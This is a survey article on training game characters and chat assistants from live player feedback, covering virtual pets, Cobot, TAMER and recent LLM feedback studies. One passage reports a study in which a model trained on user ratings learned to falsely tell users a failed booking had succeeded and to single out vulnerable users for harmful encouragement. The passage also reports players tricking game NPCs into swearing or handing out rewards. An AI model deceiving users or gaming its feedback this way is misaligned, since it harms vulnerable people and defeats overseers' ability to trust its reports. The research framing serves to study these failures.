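# Training game agents on live player feedback, and what it shows about training assistants after release

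## How an agent learns from players while they play

Training on live player feedback is a way of shaping a computer-controlled game character by how its players respond to it. The character, or *agent*, does something. The player rewards it, scolds it, talks back or walks off, and a learning program uses that response to change what the agent does next time. Game makers have tried this since the 1990s, when virtual pets learned from their owners' praise and punishment. Researchers soon followed with Cobot, a program in a text-only chat world that learned from rewards its users typed. More recently companies have applied the method to chat characters and to general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, whose users press a thumbs-up or simply ask again. Game studios still use it. The programme entry for the AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), a talk by Hyunseung Kim of the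 game company Krafton, promises lessons from training a voice-enabled teammate called PUBG Ally with real players. (An NPC is a non-player character, one that the computer controls.)

*In-play feedback* means any signal a player gives during ordinary play that goes into training the agent.

### The loop and the update rule

The agent acts, the player reacts, and the system turns the reaction into a number. The system uses that number to adjust the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation. The next player then meets an agent that behaves slightly differently.

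In the simplest version the agent keeps one number for each action, an estimate of how well that action goes down with players. After every reaction it moves the estimate a little towards what just happened:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the current estimate for action a, r is the reward that has just come in, and α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how far one reaction can move the estimate. Suppose a tavern-keeper in a fantasy game has a greeting with an estimate of 0.50. A player gives it a thumbs-up, which counts as 1, and α is 0.1:

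0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55

With a fixed α, older reactions count for less. A vote from ten votes ago counts about 35% as much as the newest one. This is useful when players' tastes change, but it also makes the estimate easy to shift. Twenty thumbs-down in a row would lower a greeting's estimate from 0.75 to 0.09.

The policy usually picks the action with the highest estimated rating, but it occasionally tries another. Otherwise, a good line that got two unlucky early votes would never be tried again. Some players therefore get a worse line so that the agent can learn. A thumbs-up rates only the line the player saw, so it doesn't show whether a better one existed.

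A table of estimates works for a character with a few stock lines, but a language model writes a new reply each time. Designers instead use a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how much people would approve of a reply, often fitted to people's comparisons of two candidate replies. Some systems learn without scoring replies. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) built a role-playing game called LIGHT, in which people talked with characters, and trained the characters to imitate the lines that the human players wrote.

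### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a deliberate judgement, such as a reward command, a star rating or a thumbs-up. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the designer interprets as a judgement, such as replying, quitting or asking for another answer. A request for a rating interrupts the game, and many players will ignore it, but every player produces behaviour that the designer can interpret.

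Inferring what people want from their behaviour takes some guesswork. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. In one version they labelled a bot message good if the person replied at all; in others the person had to write at least 20 words, or to reply joyfully. Each of these is a *proxy signal*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. The researchers call these signals coarse, and a long reply might, for example, be an angry one. It is also hard to tell which of a bot's many messages kept someone talking, and the researchers could not train a classifier to predict well how many more turns a person would take in the conversation.

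What people type can also be feedback, though researchers disagree about how useful it is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 real conversations with chatbots and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Most of it was complaint or correction, and praise was rare. Some of the praise was unsuitable for training because users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests. Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to produce better training answers, which helped on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones.

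Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is a good signal and that automated judges are bad at recognizing the improvements it produces. They gave models complaints from real conversations and asked for revised answers. A large model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, while a small model fixed 53% and 26%. Yet where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small one's. The result is limited because the experiment revised single answers and didn't train any models. In addition, on real conversations, the automated check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and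 0 is chance). The study also kept only the complaints that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, which was slightly under half. This excludes personal preferences, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

### Players and paid raters

The usual alternative to learning from live players is to hire raters. Raters follow instructions, judge what the company gives them and are paid the same whether or not the character is fun, whereas players have no instructions and want to enjoy themselves.

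In the fantasy game LIGHT, Shuster and colleagues compared players' dialogue with dialogue that paid crowdworkers had written for the same world. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers did, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "quest" 5.4 times as often. The crowdworkers wrote more about peasants and harvests. Each line from a player cost about a fifth as much as one from a crowdworker, and the only expense was advertising the game. A character trained on the players' lines will suit players better, but it will also pick up their preference for drama.

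Live players also supply *on-policy data*, which is feedback on the behaviour of the version currently being trained. Older ratings are of an earlier version, so they may reflect faults the agent no longer has, and they don't cover any it has developed since.

Hired raters are harder than players for a model to manipulate individually. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Players reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model can learn to fit its tricks to each player.

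### Three recurring failures

The first failure is that either the agent or the users can manipulate the feedback channel. These two cases need different names because they need different remedies.

*Feedback gaming* is when an agent obtains good feedback, or avoids bad feedback, by means other than doing the job well. A tavern-keeper that learned to hand out free gold just before the rating prompt would be gaming its feedback. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because the update strengthens whatever behaviour came before a good rating. Williams and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a trip through a booking tool that returned an error. The users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, the researchers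 made only 2% of the simulated users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful wishes, but it behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem. The simulated users were themselves language models following prompts, so the experiment shows that the training method can find such a strategy, but not how many real people it would work on.

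In *feedback manipulation*, users give false or strategic signals to steer what the agent learns. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call honest users "helpers" and the others "trolls". They used labels from simulated users to train a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. With only helpers, its error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rate rose to 31%. Filtering out suspicious users as well as suspicious messages lowered it to 12%, because trolls tend to offend repeatedly. But the same filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against "gaslight trolls", who send only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe.

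Crowdworkers who read a sample of public conversations with BlenderBot 3 judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality. Fewer than half of those were rude or inappropriate, and the rest were off topic, nonsensical or otherwise poor. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that a successor fine-tuned on data from the public deployment still beat the original in human evaluations, though problems remained.

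*Audience overfitting* is when an agent comes to fit the people who give the most feedback, at the expense of everyone else. It can happen even when everyone's feedback is honest. Suppose the tavern-keeper has a plain reply A and a provocative reply B, and the game shows each to 1,000 players. Of these, 900 are ordinary players who vote 2% of the time, and 100 are enthusiasts who vote 50% of the time. Assume that within each group, voters and non-voters have the same tastes.

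| | Players | Votes on each reply | Like A | Like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary players | 900 | 18 | 80% | 40% |
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 50 | 30% | 90% |
| All votes | | 68 | 43% | 77% |
| All players | 1,000 | | 75% | 45% |

The enthusiasts are a tenth of the players but cast almost three quarters of the votes, so an agent that learns from the votes will settle on B, which most players dislike. More votes of the same kind do not help, because ten times as many players would produce 680 votes per reply and the same percentages. The problem can also get worse without anyone noticing. If B drives away half of the ordinary players, its score among the remaining voters rises from 77% to 82%, so the dashboard shows an improvement as players leave the tavern.

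A designer who knew each voter's group could correct the estimate by counting every ordinary vote 50 times and every enthusiast vote twice, which recovers 75% and 45%. But the 18 ordinary votes would then carry nine tenths of the weight, and a sample that small can easily be off by ten percentage points. A log of votes also doesn't show which group each voter belongs to. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features that drew on a survey of their users, argues that the system amplifies some perspectives and marginalises others.

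*Engagement drift* is a gradual change in behaviour caused by training for time spent or return visits. It comes from the choice of proxy, so counting every player equally would not prevent it. Pang and colleagues had BlenderBot draft 20 replies at each turn and used a classifier to choose the one most likely to earn a given signal. When the signal was any reply at all, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, and crowdworkers did not prefer the new bot to the original. When the signal was a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and crowdworkers preferred the new bot by 9.5 points. When the signal was a reply of 20 words or more, crowdworkers preferred the new bot by 12 points, the largest margin, even though it was as unfriendly as the bot selected for any reply. All this came from one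 round of selection, with no retraining on the conversations that followed, so the experiment shows the direction of the drift but gives little evidence of how far repeated training would take it.

### Why games are informative

Unpaid players can leave as soon as they get bored, so whether they stay is a sign of how much they enjoy the game. In LIGHT, Shuster and colleagues compared characters that ran on a small model and a large one by recording how often players went on to another conversation. The large model contradicted itself and went off topic less often, but players were about three percentage points less likely to continue after talking with it. Paid crowdworkers gave the two models almost identical scores for fun (3.67 and 3.69), even though they marked the large model's lines as repetitive or boring more than twice as often. The fun scores therefore did not reflect the difference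 in how often players continued.

Games also give an agent many people to learn from. LIGHT, a small research project, had 13,188 players when its makers froze the data, compared with 1,052 crowdworkers for the earlier dataset. The martial-arts game *Where Winds Meet*, which has chatbot characters, had around 190,000 people playing at once on Steam, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. A strategy that works on only 2% of people would have about 3,800 targets among them.

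Some players deliberately try to make a character misbehave. When *Fortnite* added a talking Darth Vader in May 2025, a clip of him swearing was circulating within 90 minutes, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). Players of *Where Winds Meet* talked its characters into handing over quest rewards without doing the quests, according to GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards*. A trick like this changes one conversation and doesn't necessarily change the policy. But if the developer trains on the logs, it can affect what the agent learns, because a prankster's long replies and repeat visits look just like enjoyment of the character.

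## Virtual pets and a chat-world agent trained by their users, 1996–2001

Each virtual pet of the 1990s learned only from the person who had bought the game. A vocal minority of players therefore could not sway its training, and a player who gave misleading feedback affected only their own pet. The main difficulty was working out which action each stroke or slap was for, which researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. The same problem arose in 2000 for Cobot, a program in a public chat room. Cobot also learned from many users, who wanted different things and gave very unequal amounts of feedback.

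### Strokes and slaps in Creatures

*Creatures*, a 1996 game from the British company Millennium Interactive, let people raise small two-legged animals in a cartoon world. Players used a hand-shaped mouse pointer to stroke an animal, which sent it a reward signal, or slap it, which sent a punishment signal. PF.Magic's *Dogz* and *Catz* already let owners teach on-screen pets simple tricks, but *Creatures* went much further in imitating biology.

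*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), a technical paper with the same name as the game, describes an animal with a brain of roughly 1,000 simulated neurons and 5,000 connections. About 640 of the neurons each came to recognise a combination of up to four things the animal could sense. Another 16 each stood for an action, such as walking west or activating whatever the animal was looking at, and the animal took the action whose neuron fired most strongly. Learning changed the connections from the first group to the second.

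Rewards and punishments reached those connections through a simulated chemistry. Each animal carried chemicals that stood for drives, such as hunger, tiredness and the avoidance of pain. Events in the world raised or lowered the drives through two reactions:

drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

The reward chemical strengthened connections that encouraged the recent action, and the punishment chemical strengthened connections that discouraged it. The second reaction used up some of the drive, so food produced reward only in a hungry animal, and the animals learned to eat when hungry but not when full. It also meant that the owner was one source of reward among several. If an owner slapped a starving animal for eating, the meal would still produce reward while the slap produced punishment, and what the animal learned would depend on which was larger.

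Each connection had two weights, a short-term one that changed quickly and a long-term one that changed slowly. After a slap, the short-term weight jumped, and then the two moved towards each other. Suppose both weights of a discouraging connection start at 0.2, a slap lifts the short-term weight to 0.8, and the short-term weight then moves five times as fast as the long-term one. They meet at 0.3. The animal strongly avoids repeating the act for a short time, but one slap has only a small lasting effect. Grand and colleagues wanted this because an animal's first experience of a situation may be unusually bad.

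Owners seldom react at the exact moment an animal acts, so *Creatures* made connections temporarily sensitive. A connection's sensitivity rose when it carried a signal to the action the animal was taking, then decayed exponentially. A later reward or punishment had more effect on connections that were still sensitive.

Suppose, for example, that sensitivity halves every four seconds. An animal pushes a button eight seconds before its owner slaps it, eats a carrot four seconds before the slap and hits another animal one second before it. The remaining sensitivities are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.84. If the punishment divides in proportion, hitting takes 53% of it, eating 31% and the button 16%. Nearly half the punishment goes to acts that the owner may not have minded. A faster decay would concentrate the blame on the latest act, but a slow owner's slaps would then teach very little. Repetition should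 help, since hitting will come just before most of the slaps, while eating a carrot won't.

Grand and colleagues, writing before the game went on sale, reported no measurements of learning and said that sales figures would be their results. It seemed to them that the animals did learn, but they found it hard to tell how much of the animals' apparent social behaviour was genuine and how much came from people's tendency to see human qualities in things. *Little Learning Machines* (Camarena, Counter and colleagues, 2023) adds that novice players often could not see the mechanisms behind the animals' behaviour. This makes training harder, because an owner who can't tell what an animal has learned doesn't know what to correct.

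### Decision trees in Black & White

In *Black & White* (2001), from the British studio Lionhead, the player was a god who ruled villagers with the help of a trainable creature. *Artificial Intelligence in Games*, a student paper (Wexler, 2002), quotes an account of the design by Richard Evans, who led the work on the game's AI, and reproduces one of his examples. The creature stored what it had learned in three forms. Lists of values held its beliefs about particular objects, for instance that a fence obstructs walking completely (1.0) and a shallow river half as much (0.5). Perceptrons represented its desires, and decision trees held its beliefs about general types of object.

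A *perceptron* is a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In an invented example, a hunger perceptron might have two inputs, lack of energy with a weight of 0.5 and the sight of food with a weight of 0.4. If the creature's lack of energy is 0.2 and it sees food, which counts as 1, its hunger is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.50. If training lowers the second weight to 0.1, the same scene produces a hunger of 0.20. The perceptrons affected how readily the creature acted on a desire, and the trees affected what it chose to satisfy that desire.

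After the creature acted, the player could stroke it, or slap it once or several times. According to the trade publication Game Developer, the creature recorded each action and the player's reaction, then used these pairs to build a tree that predicted the player's reactions, in effect a small reward model for one person.

Evans's example concerns attacks on towns. It has nine feedback events, but five of them are enough to build a small tree:

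| Attack | Town | Defence | Tribe | Player's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| 2 | Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| 3 | Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| 4 | Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| 5 | Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |

Evans adapted ID3, an algorithm by Ross Quinlan that repeatedly divides the events by whichever attribute leaves the feedback least mixed. The measure of mixture is *entropy*. The creature's feedback was graded, but the arithmetic is easier if every positive number counts as good and every negative one as bad. If p is the share of good events in a group, the group's entropy is

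H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the feedback agrees and 1 when it is half good and half bad. The five attacks together have an entropy of 0.97. Two were on friendly towns, both with bad feedback, and three were on enemy towns, two of them with good feedback. Dividing the attacks this way lowers the average entropy, weighted by group size, to 0.55. Dividing by defence would leave 0.80 and dividing by tribe 0.95, so the tree first separates friendly towns from enemy ones. Among the three attacks on enemy towns, dividing by defence reduces the entropy to 0, while dividing by tribe leaves 0.67. Following the finished tree, the creature spares friendly towns, attacks enemy towns with weak or medium defences, and leaves strongly defended ones alone.

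This small tree correctly predicts three of the four remaining events in Evans's example, all of them punishments. The fourth is an attack on an Aztec enemy town with medium defences. The tree predicts approval, but the player's feedback was 0.0. Wexler's full tree handles this case by dividing such towns by tribe, but the creature has attacked only one Aztec town and one Greek town of that kind, so a single lukewarm reaction can become a rule.

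The algorithm also had to identify which feature of an act the player minded. After the first slap, the creature could conclude that it should spare friendly towns, weak towns or Celtic towns. The second attack ruled out the last two, because that town was also weak and Celtic and the player approved. But the algorithm could only use the attributes it had. If the player was angry because the creature had left its own village undefended, and no attribute recorded this, the tree would still divide the events by whichever attribute happened to fit. Timing was less of a problem than in *Creatures*. The player reacted to a finished act, and according to Wexler the creature didn't plan sequences of actions, so there were fewer acts that a slap could have been for.

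The creature learned from commands as well as from strokes and slaps, so one whose player often ordered it to attack one type of villager might later do so unprompted. It also copied what it saw villagers, other creatures and the player do, and it built a model of the player's personality to help it choose acts that would please. Players therefore trained it even when they did not mean to, and an order given in an emergency could affect how the creature behaved in ordinary circumstances.

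PC Gamer's *Black & White let us be flawed gods in a world* describes a creature that its owner could eventually trust to tend crops, put out fires and dance for the villagers, though it was useless in a fight and still relieved itself in the grain. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that one patient owner could teach a range of habits with very simple signals. Camarena and colleagues think the simplicity of those signals may also have limited what players could express. In their game, players attach rewards to particular events, such as collecting a crystal or standing still, and the program tracks which robot caused each event. This makes clear what each reward is for, but players have to decide beforehand what to reward.

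### Cobot in the Living Room

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move through the rooms of a mansion, talk to one another, and act by typing verbs such as "hug" or "comfort". Cobot, an agent built by a group based mainly at AT&T Labs, joined in September 1999 and connected as a human user would. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public space that usually held five to twenty people. At first it responded only when someone addressed it. It could report who interacted with whom and how often, and hold a crude conversation.

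On 10 May 2000 the researchers started a version that also acted unprompted and learned from users' reactions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, report on its first five months. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions:

| Kind of action | Number | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Nothing until the next choice |
| Topic starters | 4 | Proposed talking about sports, proposed talking about politics, or recited a sentence from the sports or the political section of the *Boston Globe* |
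| Roll calls | 2 | Started a local word game, using either a noun or a verb phrase from something a user had recently typed |
| Social commentary | 1 | Remarked on the state of the room, for example that it was quiet |
| Introductions | 1 | Introduced two users who had not yet interacted in its presence |

In a roll call, someone announces a theme in capital letters, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who feels the same joins in. The list included silence so that users could teach Cobot to be quiet. LambdaMOO's users had little patience with automated chatter, and the researchers had used a private room to tune how often Cobot spoke before releasing it in public.

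Users could give explicit feedback at any time by typing "reward" or "punish". The researchers also used verbs that people already directed at one another and at Cobot. A hug counted as approval and a spank as disapproval, but both had a smaller numerical effect than the commands. The lower weight makes sense, since people often use such verbs playfully. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a journal paper on the whole project, mentions a gesture that is harder still to interpret: "zap", which gives another user a shock of static electricity. Some users zapped people as a friendly greeting and others did it in extreme displeasure. When responding to gestures, Cobot got round this by imitating how other people had responded to the same user, or to users who had received similar treatment.

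Cobot assigned credit crudely. It attributed any reaction to the latest action it had started itself, and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones using standard reinforcement learning methods. But Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs as before, and not every user knew which behaviours the training could change. Someone who liked an answer and typed "reward" would strengthen whatever Cobot had last done unprompted, perhaps a remark about politics two minutes earlier. Isbell and colleagues accepted these mistakes as noise.

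### A separate value function for each user

A *value function* estimates how much reward each action will bring in a given situation. Isbell and colleagues learned a separate value function for each user from that user's reactions alone, rather than pooling everyone's reactions to learn one for the whole community. To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies learned for the people in the room.

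One of their three reasons was that people have different tastes, so it matters who is present. A pooled system could have treated each person's presence as another fact about the situation, but it would have had to learn how important those facts were.

Another reason to learn a separate value function for each user was speed. Cobot received fewer than 700 training examples a month, and users who saw no effect from their training would soon give up. Around 250 people took part, so a single system that recorded which of them were present would face 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations, far more than it could learn about separately. A value function for one person can leave out who else is present.

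The last reason was that the researchers expected a few users to supply a disproportionate amount of the training, and they did not want those users' preferences to dominate Cobot's behaviour towards everyone. They built in this early defence against audience overfitting before they had any data.

Each user's policy depended on a short list of features, such as how active the user was, how many of the user's regular companions were present, and whether there had just been a roll call. Each feature had a weight for each of the nine actions, and a positive weight made that action more likely. One feature was always on, so its weights reflected what the user liked regardless of circumstances.

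Mixing users' policies dilutes one user's influence as the room fills and removes it when that user leaves. Suppose everyone in the room counts equally, and one enthusiast's policy picks a roll call 99% of the time. Everyone else's policy chooses evenly among the nine actions, two of which are roll calls, and so picks one 22% of the time. With five people present, including the enthusiast, Cobot would start a roll call (0.99 + 4 × 0.22) / 5 = 37% of the time. With twenty present, it would do so 26% of the time, and after the enthusiast left, 22%. In a pooled system, the enthusiast's training could affect Cobot even when the enthusiast was absent.

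The design still gives heavy trainers an advantage. People who give little feedback contribute a nearly random policy, whatever they would actually like, so only the enthusiast steers Cobot. The correction in the tavern-keeper example, which gave more weight to each vote from a quiet group, at least used the votes that group had cast. Mixing keeps a strong preference from spreading to other people's conversations, but it can't reveal the preferences of people who stay silent. It also treats all feedback as sincere, unlike later schemes that weight users by trust.

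### What 254 users taught Cobot

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000 Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, or about one every three and a half minutes. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, which is 5%. The feedback came from 254 people, but most of them gave very little:

| Feedback events given | Users |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 218 |
| 21 to 49 | 21 |
| 50 or more | 15 |

One person, whom the researchers call User M, reacted to 594 of Cobot's actions, nearly a fifth of those that drew any feedback. Together, the 15 heaviest trainers must have given at least 1,313 reactions. The researchers had foreseen this imbalance and called the most dedicated trainers Cobot's "parents".

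User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with a probability of 0.99. Its entropy was 0.03, compared with 2.2 for an even choice among nine actions, so it must have settled almost entirely on one of the two kinds of roll call. User S, with 69 feedback events, preferred Cobot's remarks on the state of the room. The policy for S chose these with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for an even choice, and its entropy was 1.93.

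For both users, the policy's ranking of the actions closely matched the rewards they had given. The policies also affected Cobot's behaviour in the room, which shifted strongly towards roll calls when M came in and became more even again when M left.

S tried slightly harder to train Cobot than the number of events suggests. Cobot added up repeated rewards or punishments for the same action, so users could give stronger feedback by repeating it. S's feedback averaged about 1.5 in strength per event, compared with about 1.0 for M.

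A few other users had tastes that depended on the situation. User O particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot repeated itself. User C had strong preferences about what Cobot did when everybody was making roll calls one after another. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there. P's preferences there appeared to differ from those in the Living Room. The researchers' own observations of these users matched what Cobot had learned, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

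For the vast majority of users, however, the learned policy stayed close to an even choice among the nine actions. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to too little feedback and perhaps also to a lack of strong, consistent preferences. The experiment shows that an agent could learn a determined person's tastes from a few hundred reactions, and some of a person's tastes from 69. It is much weaker evidence that the community as a whole was better off. No comparison group met a Cobot that chose at random, and the researchers considered it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment in such a community.

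### Why average reward fell

Cobot's average reward went down, whereas the standard sign of success in reinforcement learning is that it goes up. The total amount of feedback, counting positive and negative alike, also fell. Isbell and colleagues argue that average reward was the wrong measure, for two reasons.

First, the tastes of LambdaMOO's users drifted. They valued novelty, and something that delighted them when it arrived could later irritate them. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe the result as "learning a moving target" in *Cobot*, the conference version of the study. They admit that this is hard to quantify, and they rely mainly on their own time as users and on what happened to other novelties in LambdaMOO.

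The second is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. Once Cobot was mostly behaving as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in the first month a user likes 30 of every 100 actions and rewards half of those, which makes 15 rewards. By the fifth month Cobot has learned the user's tastes, and the user likes 90 of every 100 actions but rewards only one in ten of them, which makes 9 rewards. The average reward, which is the usual measure, has fallen by 40% even though the user likes three times as many actions.

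Users M and S are the main evidence for this explanation. Both reacted less often as the months went by, even though Cobot's behaviour in their presence had moved towards what they had rewarded. That rules out a failure to learn their preferences. It doesn't entirely rule out boredom or inattention, which would look the same in a log of rewards.

The ambiguity of silence is a practical problem for any agent that learns from voluntary feedback. If a designer uses the simple update rule with a step size of 0.1 and counts silence as a reward of zero, an action with an estimate of 0.75 would drop to 0.26 after ten silences. The agent would abandon the action just when users had come to take it for granted, and would resume it only after complaints or new rewards. If the designer ignores silence instead, a popular action keeps its high estimate long after users have tired of it, unless someone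 punishes it. The designer needs other evidence to tell whether silent users are content or bored.

If contented users are the first to stop giving feedback, newcomers and people with complaints supply a growing share of the recent feedback. A single value function for everyone would then drift towards their wishes. Cobot's separate value function for each user gave some protection, since a newcomer's reaction did not alter the policy Cobot had learned for M.

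### Popularity and complaints

The 2006 paper also describes Cobot's effect on the community, some of which predates the reward commands. Before Cobot had any useful abilities, about 3 in every 1,000 events in the Living Room were directed at it. After it began answering questions about users' social statistics, more than 50 in every 1,000 were, over twice as many as for the next most popular resident.

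Cobot could also tell people how they ranked among its favourite "playmates", meaning those who interacted with it most. Users began competing to move up the list, and one boasted of working hard to overtake another. This competition could also have distorted Cobot's later training, when a hug counted as a reward. Anyone who hugged Cobot to climb the rankings would also have rewarded its latest action, whatever they thought of it.

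Controversial material drew even more attention. To improve Cobot's conversation, the researchers let it answer with sentences from long documents. They chose the documents partly for lines that would be entertaining and sometimes controversial enough to keep people talking. The first was the manifesto against industrial society by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Interaction with Cobot rose steeply, and some users asked it whether it was a communist.

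Some users complained that the attention Cobot attracted made the Living Room noisier, and others felt that it had changed the room's character. Part of the noise came from people who repeatedly queried Cobot out loud, and punishing Cobot would not have stopped them. Isbell and colleagues therefore added controls that worked without learning. Anyone could use a "silence" command to stop Cobot from speaking aloud for a random time, although it could still whisper to individuals. A group of trusted regulars could order it to ignore a particular player. Users could also opt out of its statistical models and still talk to it.

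## What people mean when they reward a game agent, 2006–2019

Cobot's designers passed its users' rewards to a standard learning program designed to maximize total reward over time. That is a sensible way to treat points in a game, but a person who presses a reward button may mean that the last act was right, that the agent is doing better than before, or even that it should do a particular thing next. From 2006 onwards, researchers tested these interpretations by having people train simple characters, usually in small games. They found that a program based on the wrong interpretation can fail even when its trainer is honest and attentive and knows the task well.

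### Sophie's Kitchen

The robotics researchers Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal described an early test in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). They built *Sophie's Kitchen*, a video game in which players taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to fetch the ingredients and utensils, combine them in a workable order and put the result in the oven. Players could not control Sophie directly, but used the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1. The reward could apply to Sophie's behaviour in general or to one object, such as the bowl.

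Sophie learned by *Q-learning*, which extends the simple update rule to tasks with several steps:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next. The new term adds the value of the best action a′ available in s′, so an action that leads to a better situation gains value even if it earns no reward itself. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Sophie's was 0.75, so a reward three steps away counted for 42% of an immediate one.

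This rule credits a reward to whatever Sophie has just done. But 15 of the 18 people in the first experiment gave a reward to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved praise, so these players were presumably suggesting that Sophie pick it up. The program instead strengthened Sophie's previous action, which might have been putting down the eggs.

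Thomaz and Breazeal then gave some players a separate guidance channel. These players could click on an object to limit Sophie's next action to those involving that object, and use the reward bar to judge what Sophie had done. They needed roughly half as many practice runs and actions to teach the task, and fewer of their runs ended in failure. The experiment shows that people had useful advice to give and had been using the reward bar to give it. It doesn't show how much of the earlier trouble came from misread rewards, because part of the gain must have come from the hints themselves, which rule out many bad actions.

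The players also gave mostly positive rewards. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 16 of the 18 gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was generally at its worst. Over the whole experiment, 69.8% of rewards were positive. In two later experiments with other games, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers had Tetris agents that could not clear ten lines a game.

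### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed a different way to use the button. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that trainers have already considered the consequences of the agent's action when they press it. Someone watching Tetris can see that a badly placed piece will cause trouble ten moves later, and can punish it at once. The program therefore only has to predict what the trainer would approve of, without working out the long-term effects itself.

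At each step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has given any feedback since the last step. If there is none, it leaves its model alone.
2. If there is feedback, it compares the reward with the one its model predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It predicts the trainer's reward for every action it could take now.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

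The model is an early example of a reward model, fitted to one trainer during play. The agent doesn't treat silence as feedback, so a trainer can stop responding once the behaviour is good enough without undoing it. This avoids one problem Cobot had when satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

The agent normally doesn't try actions at random. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward eventually falls below that of another, and the agent tries the other one. This works when the trainer knows which actions are good, but the agent may never try a good move that the trainer hasn't thought of.

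In fast games, the program must also work out which action a reward was for. Knox and Stone used a probability distribution over people's reaction times. For *Mountain Car*, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one, they assumed that a reward was for something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. *Creatures* gave most of the blame to the latest action, but TAMER gives none to an action too recent for the trainer to have reacted to.

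Nine people trained Tetris agents. After each trainer had done two practice runs, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines a game by the third game. The most comparable method cleared 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. Other automatic methods eventually did far better. One reached 586,103 lines a game, but it needed 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Human feedback improved the agents quickly but led to lower final scores than these methods. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

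In *Mountain Car*, agents trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned automatic learner for the first five attempts. After that, the automatic learner did about as well. People without a computer science background did as well as the others or slightly better, although there were only four of them.

### Why looking ahead fails

TAMER in effect sets the discount factor to 0. It takes the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, without counting any rewards that might follow. Although looking ahead would let an agent plan a route to a reward it had already learned about, planning with human rewards can make the agent avoid the goal.

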